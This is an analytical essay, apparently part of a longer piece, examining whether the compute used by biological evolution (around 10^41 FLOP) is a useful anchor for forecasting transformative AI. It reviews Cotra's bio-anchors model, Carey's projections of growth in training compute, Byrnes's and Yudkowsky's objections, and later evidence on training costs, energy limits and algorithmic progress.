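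Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, but she also thought there was about a 90% chance that evolution's compute or less would be enough. These numbers are consistent because the 10% is only her probability that the minimum compute falls roughly where the evolution anchor puts it. The 90% also includes the five hypotheses that require less compute, since 10^41 FLOP is enough if 10^31 is.

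Even within the evolution anchor, she gave the distribution a long tail towards lower values, so amounts far below the median of 10^41 FLOP remain plausible. One reason is that natural populations are as large as their habitats can support, which is probably far larger than a programmer would need. Another is that survival in the wild depends heavily on chance, while programmers could test more directly for the abilities they want. She skewed the lifetime anchor the other way, towards higher values.

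She considered lowering the whole evolution distribution but decided against it, partly because she might have undercounted evolution's computation. Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon network at 10^38 FLOP. That would be odd, since the evolution anchor is meant for people who expect AI training to be less efficient than gradient descent has been so far.

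Cotra had three main reasons for her 90%. She thought a programmer could improve on natural selection in the ways just described. She also noted that AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with much less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP. By her estimates, the world's animals do that much computation in a few hundredths of a second. If AI training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

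AlphaStar is weaker evidence than it looks. It plays one game, and it learned partly from games between human players. Simulated robots that learn to walk are better evidence, because nobody has to show them how. But walking and seeing are much older abilities than human reasoning, so success with them may be poor evidence of what was hard to evolve in humans.

Her third reason was that 10^41 FLOP is almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could afford in 2020. A developer with that much could train a model a hundred million times larger than any in existence, on far more data than current trends suggest it would need. Few experts had considered such a project, so she thought they had little basis for confidently predicting that it would fail. That is a good point, but it gives little support for being 90% confident that the project would succeed. Cotra accepted that someone could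 reasonably put the chance of needing more than evolution's compute at 25% instead of 10%, though she did not see how anyone could defend 50%.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who reworked the forecast with his own inputs, cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. On its own, this change makes little difference to the middle of the forecast. Adding up Cotra's weights in order of increasing compute gives 35% before the medium-horizon network and 65% after it, so the halfway point is at about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. If all seven percentage points went to hypotheses that need less compute than that, the totals would be 42% and 72%, and the halfway point would stay in the same place. The weight on evolution mainly affects the estimated probability that transformative AI will need an enormous amount of compute.

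### The designers' contribution

Carey also guessed that AGI would be easier to build than the brain-evolution milestone suggests. To reach the milestone, a computer has to discover the learning algorithm itself, as evolution did. Carey thought human designers were more likely to supply all or most of the algorithm, which would take hardly any compute compared with simulating evolution.

"Hardly any" is fair even if we count the designers' own thinking. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 10,000 researchers working day and night for thirty years would use about 10^28 FLOP. If they also needed a million experiments of 10^28 FLOP each, the total would be 10^34, one ten-millionth of Cotra's figure for evolution. So if people can find the algorithm, the evolution anchor is almost certainly far too high.

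The difficulty is that Carey's argument depends on the engineering premise in the argument from problem difficulty, which is that competent engineers can solve a problem that evolution solved. He judges this likely but doesn't argue for it separately. He was also unsure how much compute AGI would take once designers had supplied the algorithm, and thought AGI could arrive before or after his AlphaGo Zero-games milestone of about 9 × 10^27 FLOP.

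### Which part of AI development resembles evolution?

Whether a training run should need as much compute as evolution depends partly on whether it is the part of AI development that corresponds to evolution. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes explains why people often think it is. When a program learns to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, repeatedly edits an inner algorithm, which plays the game. Similarly, natural selection edited the genome, and through it the algorithm that runs in the brain.

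Byrnes argues that AGI will not come about in this way. The version of the analogy he rejects has three parts:

- People write an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner one.
- The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, so the programmers may have no idea how the inner algorithm works or even how it learns.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, and can work on new problems without further help from the outer one. A person who gets a hard question, for example, doesn't need several generations of descendants to answer it.

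He thinks AGI could easily have two of these features but doubts it will have all three. He prefers an analogy in which the genome corresponds to the source code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult's way of thinking to the trained model. In this analogy, engineers do what evolution did for the brain.

A third possibility is that only pretraining corresponds to evolution. Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict a huge amount of text, then train it further for particular uses. On this view, pretraining gives the model general abilities before that further training, much as evolution gives a baby a brain that is ready to learn.

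| What corresponds to evolution | What corresponds to a lifetime of learning | Biological total to compare with a training run |
|---|---|---|
| The whole training run | What the trained model learns while in use | 10^41 FLOP |
| The engineers' design work | The whole training run | 10^24 FLOP |
| Pretraining | Further training, and learning while in use | 10^41 FLOP for pretraining, 10^24 for the rest |

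Choosing between the first two rows changes the expected compute by seventeen orders of magnitude, far more than any correction to the number of worms would.

#### Byrnes's reasons

Byrnes points out that engineers who copy nature, as the pioneers of flight did, do not usually copy evolution. AI researchers had also designed every well-known learning algorithm themselves, and at most used automated searches to adjust a few settings.

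Byrnes explains this by saying that automated search works best for finding algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks, for example, runs in milliseconds, so a search can test it millions of times, and it has to contain an enormous number of details about how trucks look. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks to run, so each test uses a lot of compute, and Byrnes thinks it works by a few simple principles that people can understand.

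The first half of this explanation is convincing, and the same problem would make rerunning evolution take a lot of compute. The second half is less certain, because nobody knows how complicated the brain's learning algorithm is. If Worden's disputed limit of 1.25 megabytes is correct, the whole design of a brain would be no longer than a program of about 30,000 lines. Engineers often write longer programs, but they usually know what the program is supposed to do.

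AutoML-Zero is a partial exception to Byrnes's historical claim, but the learning method its search found was gradient descent, which people had already invented.

Byrnes argues that a good learning algorithm also needs the right goals, size and surroundings. This could explain why evolution took so long to produce a technological civilisation, even if people can design a learning algorithm for AGI. Early humans had little reason to start exchanging ideas, because an exchange needs both people with ideas to share and people who listen. Today's programmers can give an AI access to a culture already full of ideas.

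#### Is pretraining more like evolution or childhood?

One reason to compare pretraining with evolution is that a pretrained language model can often do a new task after seeing only a few examples, without any change to its parameters. It seems to have acquired a way of learning as well as a lot of knowledge, which is what the first and third rows of the table require.

But the quantities involved in training GPT-3 look more like those of a human lifetime than those of evolution. GPT-3's text amounted to about 100 lifetimes of reading, while evolution's 10^41 FLOP is as much as 10^17 lifetimes of computation by a human brain. GPT-3 also has 175 billion parameters, according to Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, compared with 750 million bytes in the genome. Everything evolution passed on had to fit in the genome, but pretraining has no such bottleneck, so it can store facts directly,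 as a brain does when it learns.

Byrnes accepts that GPT-3 learns in a sense when it processes a prompt, but does not think this would be enough for AGI. When people think about a hard problem, they keep changing their understanding and building on the changes. He expects AGI to work like this too, with the learning algorithm still running while the system is in use. If he is right, training is better compared to a lifetime than to evolution, because an outer search would not produce a finished inner algorithm.

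#### How cheap could a lifetime be?

If a training run corresponds to a lifetime, it might need even less compute than Cotra's lifetime anchor. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes (2021) supposes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from today's neural networks, and that people could understand it but have not yet worked it out. He says he does not exactly believe these assumptions, but if they hold, he thinks it plausible (more than 25% likely) that training would eventually cost less than $10 million.

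Cotra raised the lifetime figure a thousandfold partly because people tend to build less efficient things than nature does. Byrnes objects that this counts the same inefficiency twice, because the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s already allows for the difficulty of doing a neuron's work on a computer. Engineers who understood the algorithm might also avoid simulating neurons altogether. His example is a circuit of thirty neurons that produces a regular rhythm, which a programmer could replace with one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

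Cotra also argued that if a lifetime's compute were enough, some company would already have used it to make a fortune. This is strong evidence that existing methods need more compute than that, but it does not apply to an algorithm that nobody has discovered. The scenario is also hard to test, because someone can always say that the efficient algorithm is still missing, and nobody can measure how much compute it needs until it is found.

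### Does a FLOP in a brain count for the same as a FLOP on a chip?

All these comparisons assume that an amount of computation in biology tells us something about the amount an AI needs. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thinks they are useless for forecasting. The essay is a partly imaginary dialogue that covers several decades. In about 2006, someone adds up the computation of all brains before modern humans, gets 10^43 operations and concludes that AGI is a long way off. (Yudkowsky admits that he has forgotten the exact figure.)

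Yudkowsky replies that a human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that the first AGI should use the same amount, or that it will arrive when computers can draw that much power. Brains and computers use energy too differently. He argues that they also use computation very differently, and that people miss this only because they know less about computation than about energy. For instance, most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps a second one after another, which lets it use methods that a brain cannot.

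He thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed to build AGI at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot on a graph. Evolution provides a single data point about the third, for a method that requires no knowledge.

The evolution figure of 10^43 was therefore predictably too high. Yudkowsky says he dismissed it in 2006, although he did not yet know that gradient descent would become the main method. He only had to expect that researchers would learn something useful about designing a mind, since simulating evolution appealed mainly because it required no such knowledge. A forecaster who treats the figure as equally likely to be too high or too low ignores that expected progress.

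Cotra assumed that progress in algorithms halves the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Yudkowsky thinks steady halving is the wrong model, because it implies that researchers using 2006 techniques could have matched any AI result of 2021 with only about fifty times as much compute. He finds this absurd, since the techniques for training deep networks barely existed in 2006. He thinks the builders of AGI will probably use a quite different method rather than a more efficient version of the one Cotra describes.

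#### Too high, but perhaps still a bound

The 20-watt example is a good objection to using evolution's compute as a prediction, but a weaker one to using it as an upper bound. The brain runs on 20 watts, but an AI could need far more power because computers use far more energy for the same work. Byrnes estimates very roughly that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s would use 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. Engineers would probably use compute more efficiently than evolution did, however, because gradient descent gets much more information from each trial than random mutation does, and engineers can avoid some of nature's waste. A biological figure can serve as an upper bound if engineers use the resource at least as efficiently as nature did. This is false for watts and can't be assumed for other resources, but it is plausible for the FLOP spent on searching.

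Karnofsky uses Cotra's method to put bounds on the date of transformative AI, not to pinpoint it. He calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" because machine learning progresses much faster than natural trial and error. He also argues that essentially rerunning the whole history of natural selection should make it possible to rediscover whatever is unique about human brains. This is his reply to people who believe that human brains reason in a way no current kind of AI can match.

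Yudkowsky and Karnofsky therefore agree that the figure is probably much too high, but they disagree about whether it is worth knowing. A limit of 10^41 FLOP is of no interest to someone who expects AGI within a few years, and Yudkowsky thinks that paying attention to it makes people reason worse. It is more useful to someone who thinks that human-level AI may be impossible, or that no amount of computing power would help. It gives that person a reason to think that a finite and roughly known amount of computation would be enough, provided that evolution was not too lucky and that simulating the world does not require too much computation.

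#### Searching the right space

Karnofsky's argument also doesn't fully support Cotra's 90% estimate. He describes a rerun of natural selection, while her estimate is about what people could do with the algorithms and network designs of 2020. Using 10^41 FLOP to train an enormous neural network by gradient descent would be very different from evolving animals, and evolution's success does not show that such training would work.

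Jennifer Lin's doubt about the space of brain designs is relevant to AI training because current methods might be searching a space that contains nothing like human intelligence. Cotra considered a related problem, in which the space contains a transformative model but gradient descent keeps getting stuck before finding it. More compute might help gradient descent find that model, but it would not help if the space contained nothing like human intelligence.

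Cotra saw no strong reason to expect either kind of failure. Simple versions of gradient descent had already produced many useful abilities, including language, which she thought would be important for many transformative tasks. Yudkowsky disagreed, and suspected in 2021 that scaling up the design behind GPT-3 would stop producing large improvements fairly soon. Cotra was closer to the truth about scaling. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of her forecast, agrees, although it no longer considers her dates plausible. The success of larger models makes Lin's worry less pressing but does not refute it, since a space can contain very capable systems and still lack some ability that humans have.

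### What language models inherit from people

Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, could write and answer questions. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost seventeen orders of magnitude less than Cotra's estimate for evolution. This does not directly show that evolution's computation was unnecessary, because PaLM learned from text written by people, and evolution produced those people.

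A student can learn calculus in a year, although mathematicians took centuries to develop it. This shows that learning calculus is much easier than inventing it, but not that the centuries of work were unnecessary. Similarly, a language model can learn concepts, facts and ways of arguing that people have already worked out. The compute used to train it includes what it takes to learn these things from people, but not what it took to produce them.

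Text is also a far richer source of information than natural selection. Hledík and colleagues derived a bound implying that a test of one candidate's fitness supplies at most about two bits. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Even if each token supplied only one bit of useful information, the total would be 3 × 10^11 bits, fifty times as much as the human genome can hold. Much of the saving in compute may come from this text rather than from a better search method than evolution.

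For a forecaster, it doesn't matter where the compute savings come from. Developers can use text that already exists without repeating evolution. But even if models trained on text became transformative, we still wouldn't know how much compute it takes to develop intelligence without help from intelligent beings, which is what the brain-evolution milestone is meant to measure.

Text alone is not enough, however. Neither a worm nor most computer programs could learn anything from a library. Engineers had to design networks and training methods that could turn text into general abilities, and they did this without simulating evolution. Byrnes regards GPT-3 as great evidence that a learning algorithm that people design and understand can acquire a common-sense picture of the world. This supports Carey's view that designers can produce the algorithm without using much compute, even though the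 designers, like the text, are products of evolution.

Systems that learn without human examples, such as AlphaGo Zero and the simulated walkers, provide clearer evidence about how much compute it takes to learn from scratch. But their abilities were narrow, and people still chose the tasks and built the simulated worlds. A much more informative experiment would be to put many artificial agents in a simulated world with no human text and measure how much compute they needed to develop a language and start accumulating knowledge. Like the early humans Byrnes describes, the agents would have no culture to learn from until they created one.

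## How far off is the milestone, and how have forecasts built on it fared?

The largest AI training run with a public estimate used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even a low estimate for the brain-evolution milestone, 10^41 FLOP, is more than fourteen orders of magnitude larger. Carey and Cotra both forecast how quickly AI developers would close gaps like this. Training runs have since grown more slowly than the trend Carey extended, while algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra expected.

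### Did training runs grow as Carey projected?

In July 2018, Carey took the compute of the largest training runs to be doubling every 3.5 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase every year. Hardware was getting ten times cheaper only every four to twelve years, so by his calculation the cost of the largest project had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary runs, and asked when the money would run out:

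- A technology company might spend $20 billion on one project, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach that in 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of the country's annual output, as it did at the peak of the Manhattan Project. That would allow five to six years.
- New chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add another three to four years.

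The trend would therefore end within 3.5 to 10 years, when the largest runs used between 10^7 and 5 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, or about 10^27 to 5 × 10^33 FLOP. (A slip in the formula for rising costs makes the dates slightly late, but correcting it moves none of them by as much as a year.)

Growth slowed long before it reached any of these limits. Had the trend continued, a training run would have used about 10^27 FLOP by early 2022. PaLM, which Google announced that April, used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 450 times less. Epoch AI later concluded that OpenAI had overestimated the growth rate, and saw evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it.

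The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. That is about 3,100 times Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, or a doubling every seven months since 2018. If the trend he extended had continued, the largest run by July 2025 would have used more than 5,000 times as much compute as Grok 4.

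Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, about a fortieth of what Carey thought a company could spend, so money was not the obstacle. Carey had described his dates as upper bounds and said that the trend might stop sooner, so his forecast was not strictly wrong. He was also more cautious than OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who told a US congressional committee that he expected the trend to last another five years. That would have required a training run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2023, more than forty times the compute used to train Grok 4.

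Carey expected the trend to pass his median estimate for the human-childhood milestone, 7 million petaflop/s-days, within 3.5 years, but Grok 4 only came close after seven. The date also depends on the estimate of the brain's speed. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s instead of Carey's 10^18, training PaLM in 2022 already took more compute than a childhood.

More recent models may have taken more compute to train than Grok 4. Developers often publish too little to calculate this compute directly, so Epoch AI sometimes infers it from benchmark scores. But the available hardware limits how large a training run can be. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, so each chip averaged about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At that rate, Colossus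 2 could do 7 × 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days, about fifteen times the compute of Grok 4, but would need 3.7 trillion years to do 10^41 FLOP.

### How long would it take to close the gap?

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The remaining gap is a factor of 10^41 ÷ (5 × 10^26), or 2 × 10^14, so the time needed to close it is:

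*log(2 × 10^14) ÷ log(5) ≈ 20 years*

On this trend, a training run would use as much compute as evolution in about 2046. Epoch AI's range for the growth rate, four- to sixfold a year, puts this 18 to 24 years away. Reaching the top of Carey's range, 3 × 10^51 FLOP, would take only 35 years.

These dates assume growth that nobody could sustain for that long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. If runs stop getting longer, developers will have to buy chips faster or accept slower growth after 2027.

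#### Cost

Training Grok 4 cost about $1 per 10^18 FLOP. At that price, 10^41 FLOP would cost $10^23, or about a billion years of world economic output at roughly $10^14 a year.

Chips are getting cheaper, but not nearly fast enough to make the simulation affordable. Epoch AI reports that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Twenty years of growth at that rate would make computation about 3,000 times cheaper, but the simulation would still cost roughly 300,000 years of world output. For compute to grow fivefold a year, spending on the largest run must grow about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, spending would rise from $490 million in 2025 to more than the world's annual output in about ten years.

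The table shows what happens if spending grows at that rate until it reaches a limit, after which compute grows only as fast as chips improve. The two lower limits are Carey's.

| Most that anyone will spend on one run | When spending reaches the limit | Compute at that point | When a run reaches 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 2028 | 7 × 10^28 FLOP | About 2099 |
| $200 billion | 2030 | 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP | About 2093 |
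| The world's annual output | 2035 | 6 × 10^33 FLOP | About 2077 |

All three dates assume that chips keep improving by 49% a year for at least fifty years. According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected prices to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. If they do, none of the runs in the table could reach 10^41 FLOP, not even the one costing the whole world's output.

#### Energy

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or 1.1 × 10^15 joules. That works out to about 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. If a developer could roughly double that efficiency to 10^12 FLOP per joule, 10^41 FLOP would take 10^29 joules. The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year in all forms, so this is more than 160 million years of present energy use.

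Epoch AI estimates in *Data on AI Models* that hardware became about twelve times more energy-efficient over ten years. At that pace, it would be about 76 years before the world's current annual energy use could power the run. Physical limits may prevent hardware from ever becoming that efficient. At the thermodynamic minimum of about 10^-19 joules for a 32-bit operation, 10^41 operations would take 10^22 joules, or almost seventeen years of world energy use.

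So the dates in the table are too early. If electricity costs five cents per kilowatt-hour, $200 billion buys 1.4 × 10^19 joules, enough for only about 10^38 operations at the thermodynamic minimum energy per operation. Lower-precision arithmetic would reduce that minimum, and reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go below it. But using reversible computers would require developing a new kind of computer rather than continuing the current trend for another sixty years.

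### Would better algorithms help?

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Epoch AI measured a gain of about threefold a year for language models. Multiplying physical compute by this gain gives effective compute. If the same gains applied to a rerun of evolution, the gap would close in about twelve years instead of twenty.

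There is little reason to think all the improvements in language models would apply to a rerun of evolution. Language models have improved partly because developers choose better training text and design networks that learn from it more efficiently, but a rerun of evolution has no text to learn from. The computation it needs depends on how many candidates it has to test and how much computation it takes to simulate each one's brain and surroundings, so an improvement helps only if it reduces one of these.

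Some improvements would probably bring the milestone closer. A network that does a neuron's work with fewer operations would reduce the compute needed to simulate each brain. Low-precision arithmetic could also help, and Epoch AI credits it with an eightfold reduction in the power needed for a given amount of training. But the EGGROLL method made evolution strategies about a hundred times faster on large models without reducing the number of trials they need. And if a language model suggests the mutations, the search is no longer a rerun of evolution, because it starts with what people already know.

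Nobody has measured the rate of progress for evolving general intelligence. Researchers would need to compare the compute used by two successful searches, and they do not have even one. They also cannot safely borrow the rate from another field because, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, apparent rates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of ten between tasks.

Cotra's evolution anchor differs because it concerns training AI with the algorithms of 2020, so algorithmic progress since then counts towards it. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the median of her lifetime anchor but twelve orders of magnitude below 10^41.

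### Cotra's forecast

Cotra combined her estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI with a forecast of what a developer could afford. Epoch AI reports that her model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander.

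She assumed that after 2025 the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and spending on the largest run would double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the largest economy. With algorithmic progress halving the required compute every two to three years, effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year.

Effective compute has grown much faster than forecast. In 2025, John Crox compared the forecast with Epoch AI's measurements, which showed physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, for a combined growth of about 10.7-fold. Alexander says that Cotra had expected combined growth of 3.6-fold. He gives the same figure for the measured growth in physical compute, so one of the two may be a mistake, but a forecast of either 2.5 or 3.6 was far too low. Over five years, the difference between 3.6 and 10.7 compounds to a factor of more than 200.

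Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every sixteen months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not test their ideas on a model that did not exist yet. This worry was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. Alexander thinks that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while frontier models still had plenty of room to improve.

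Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Alexander argues that correcting her estimate of it alone would have brought her forecast very close to current expectations. He also credits her with seeing that larger training runs would drive progress, and thinks she was nearly right about spending and chip prices.

Crox also updated a later model by Tom Davidson, which built on Cotra's and allowed for AI speeding up AI research. The update moved the forecast date for automating the whole economy roughly ten years earlier, to about 2030. Faster growth in effective compute explains only about half of that change. The rest comes from the much less certain assumption that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

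#### Did the evolution anchor matter?

Alexander claims that Cotra's strangest anchors hardly affected her result, because the highest and lowest ones cancel out. The forecast barely changes if we keep only the most plausible anchor, which is based on a network like the human brain that learns from examples lasting hours or days.

Her published weights support this claim for the median, which stays at around 3 × 10^34 FLOP when the evolution and lifetime anchors are removed. Removing them affects the ends of the forecast more. The evolution anchor accounts for some of the probability that AI will not arrive this century, and the lifetime anchor accounts for some of the probability that it will arrive very soon. Someone deciding how to prepare for an early arrival might care more about the probability of one than about the median.

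The forecast also turned out to be weakest at its ends. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn had criticised the model for using fixed values for the rates of progress instead of ranges. Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, warned that such a complicated model could depend on one or two uncertain numbers. Using a range for the rate of algorithmic progress would have given early dates more weight, regardless of the assumptions about evolution.

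Alexander also thinks that we can now rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems already complete most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, yet he does not consider them AGI. But that anchor may still be right. His argument confuses the length of the tasks a model can complete with Cotra's horizon, which concerns feedback during training and may be only a second even for a model that later completes day-long tasks. And by the estimate above, Grok 4 was trained with the equivalent of 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, at least a hundred times less than the short-horizon median.

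### What can AI do with this much compute?

By late 2026, AI systems could solve problems that had defeated expert mathematicians. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out how to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

In November, the AI blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the report is right, the proof is far beyond what the eighteen-year-old in Carey's childhood milestone could do.

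The same systems have obvious weaknesses. thezvi complains that AI still writes very badly. In December, thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model, was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

No good public figure exists for the compute used to train these models, but spending gives a rough upper limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At the price per FLOP of Grok 4's training, a year of that spending buys 4 × 10^28 FLOP, which has to cover experiments and serving customers as well as training. Chips have become somewhat cheaper since Grok 4 was trained, and other developers may spend more, so 10^29 FLOP is a generous limit for any one model. By Cotra's estimate, the world's animals do that much computation in less than three hours.

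#### More compute does not always mean a better model

These comparisons treat compute as a guide to ability, but it is only a loose one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it much better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. One suspected reason is that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had made.

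OpenAI has published a more direct measure of pretraining, based on how well a model predicts text it has not seen. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models became much more capable in that time, mostly through further training and by learning to reason at length before answering. Pretraining then improved sharply from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that the company's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics once their predictions reached a certain accuracy. thezvi accepts his account but doubts it shows that better prediction caused the change.

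Even an accurate estimate of total compute for the evolution anchor could therefore be a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear. For example, nobody predicted from a compute estimate that AI would be able to do research mathematics before it could write good prose.

### Are these systems close to AGI?

Alexander puts the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. The later dates come mainly from people who expect today's methods to fail. Pachocki thinks AI research could change as suddenly as mathematics did. In an essay covered by The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he worried that nobody was prepared for "a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence".

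Whether the evolution anchor's prediction about training compute holds up depends on who is right. If today's systems are nearly transformative, developers have reached that point with at most 10^29 FLOP. Six years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year would make that equivalent to about 7 × 10^31 FLOP in 2020, so the anchor would be too high by around nine orders of magnitude. If the systems lack something essential, the missing part may need far more compute, but a defender of the anchor would still have to explain why proving theorems took so little.

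The argument from problem difficulty gains some support even if AGI is still far away. Shulman and Bostrom asked how easily engineers could reproduce what evolution had achieved, and engineers have now reproduced a good deal of human reasoning without anything like evolution's search. But they had help from human text, so the evidence is weaker for abilities that people rarely write down.

None of this affects the milestone as an upper bound, but the cost and energy required make it very unlikely that anyone will rerun evolution in a world economy like today's. Carey noted in 2018 that the trend in training compute could last much beyond a decade only if the economy started growing tenfold or more every year, and the main cause he could imagine for that was extremely powerful AI. So anyone who can afford to rerun evolution will probably have AGI already.
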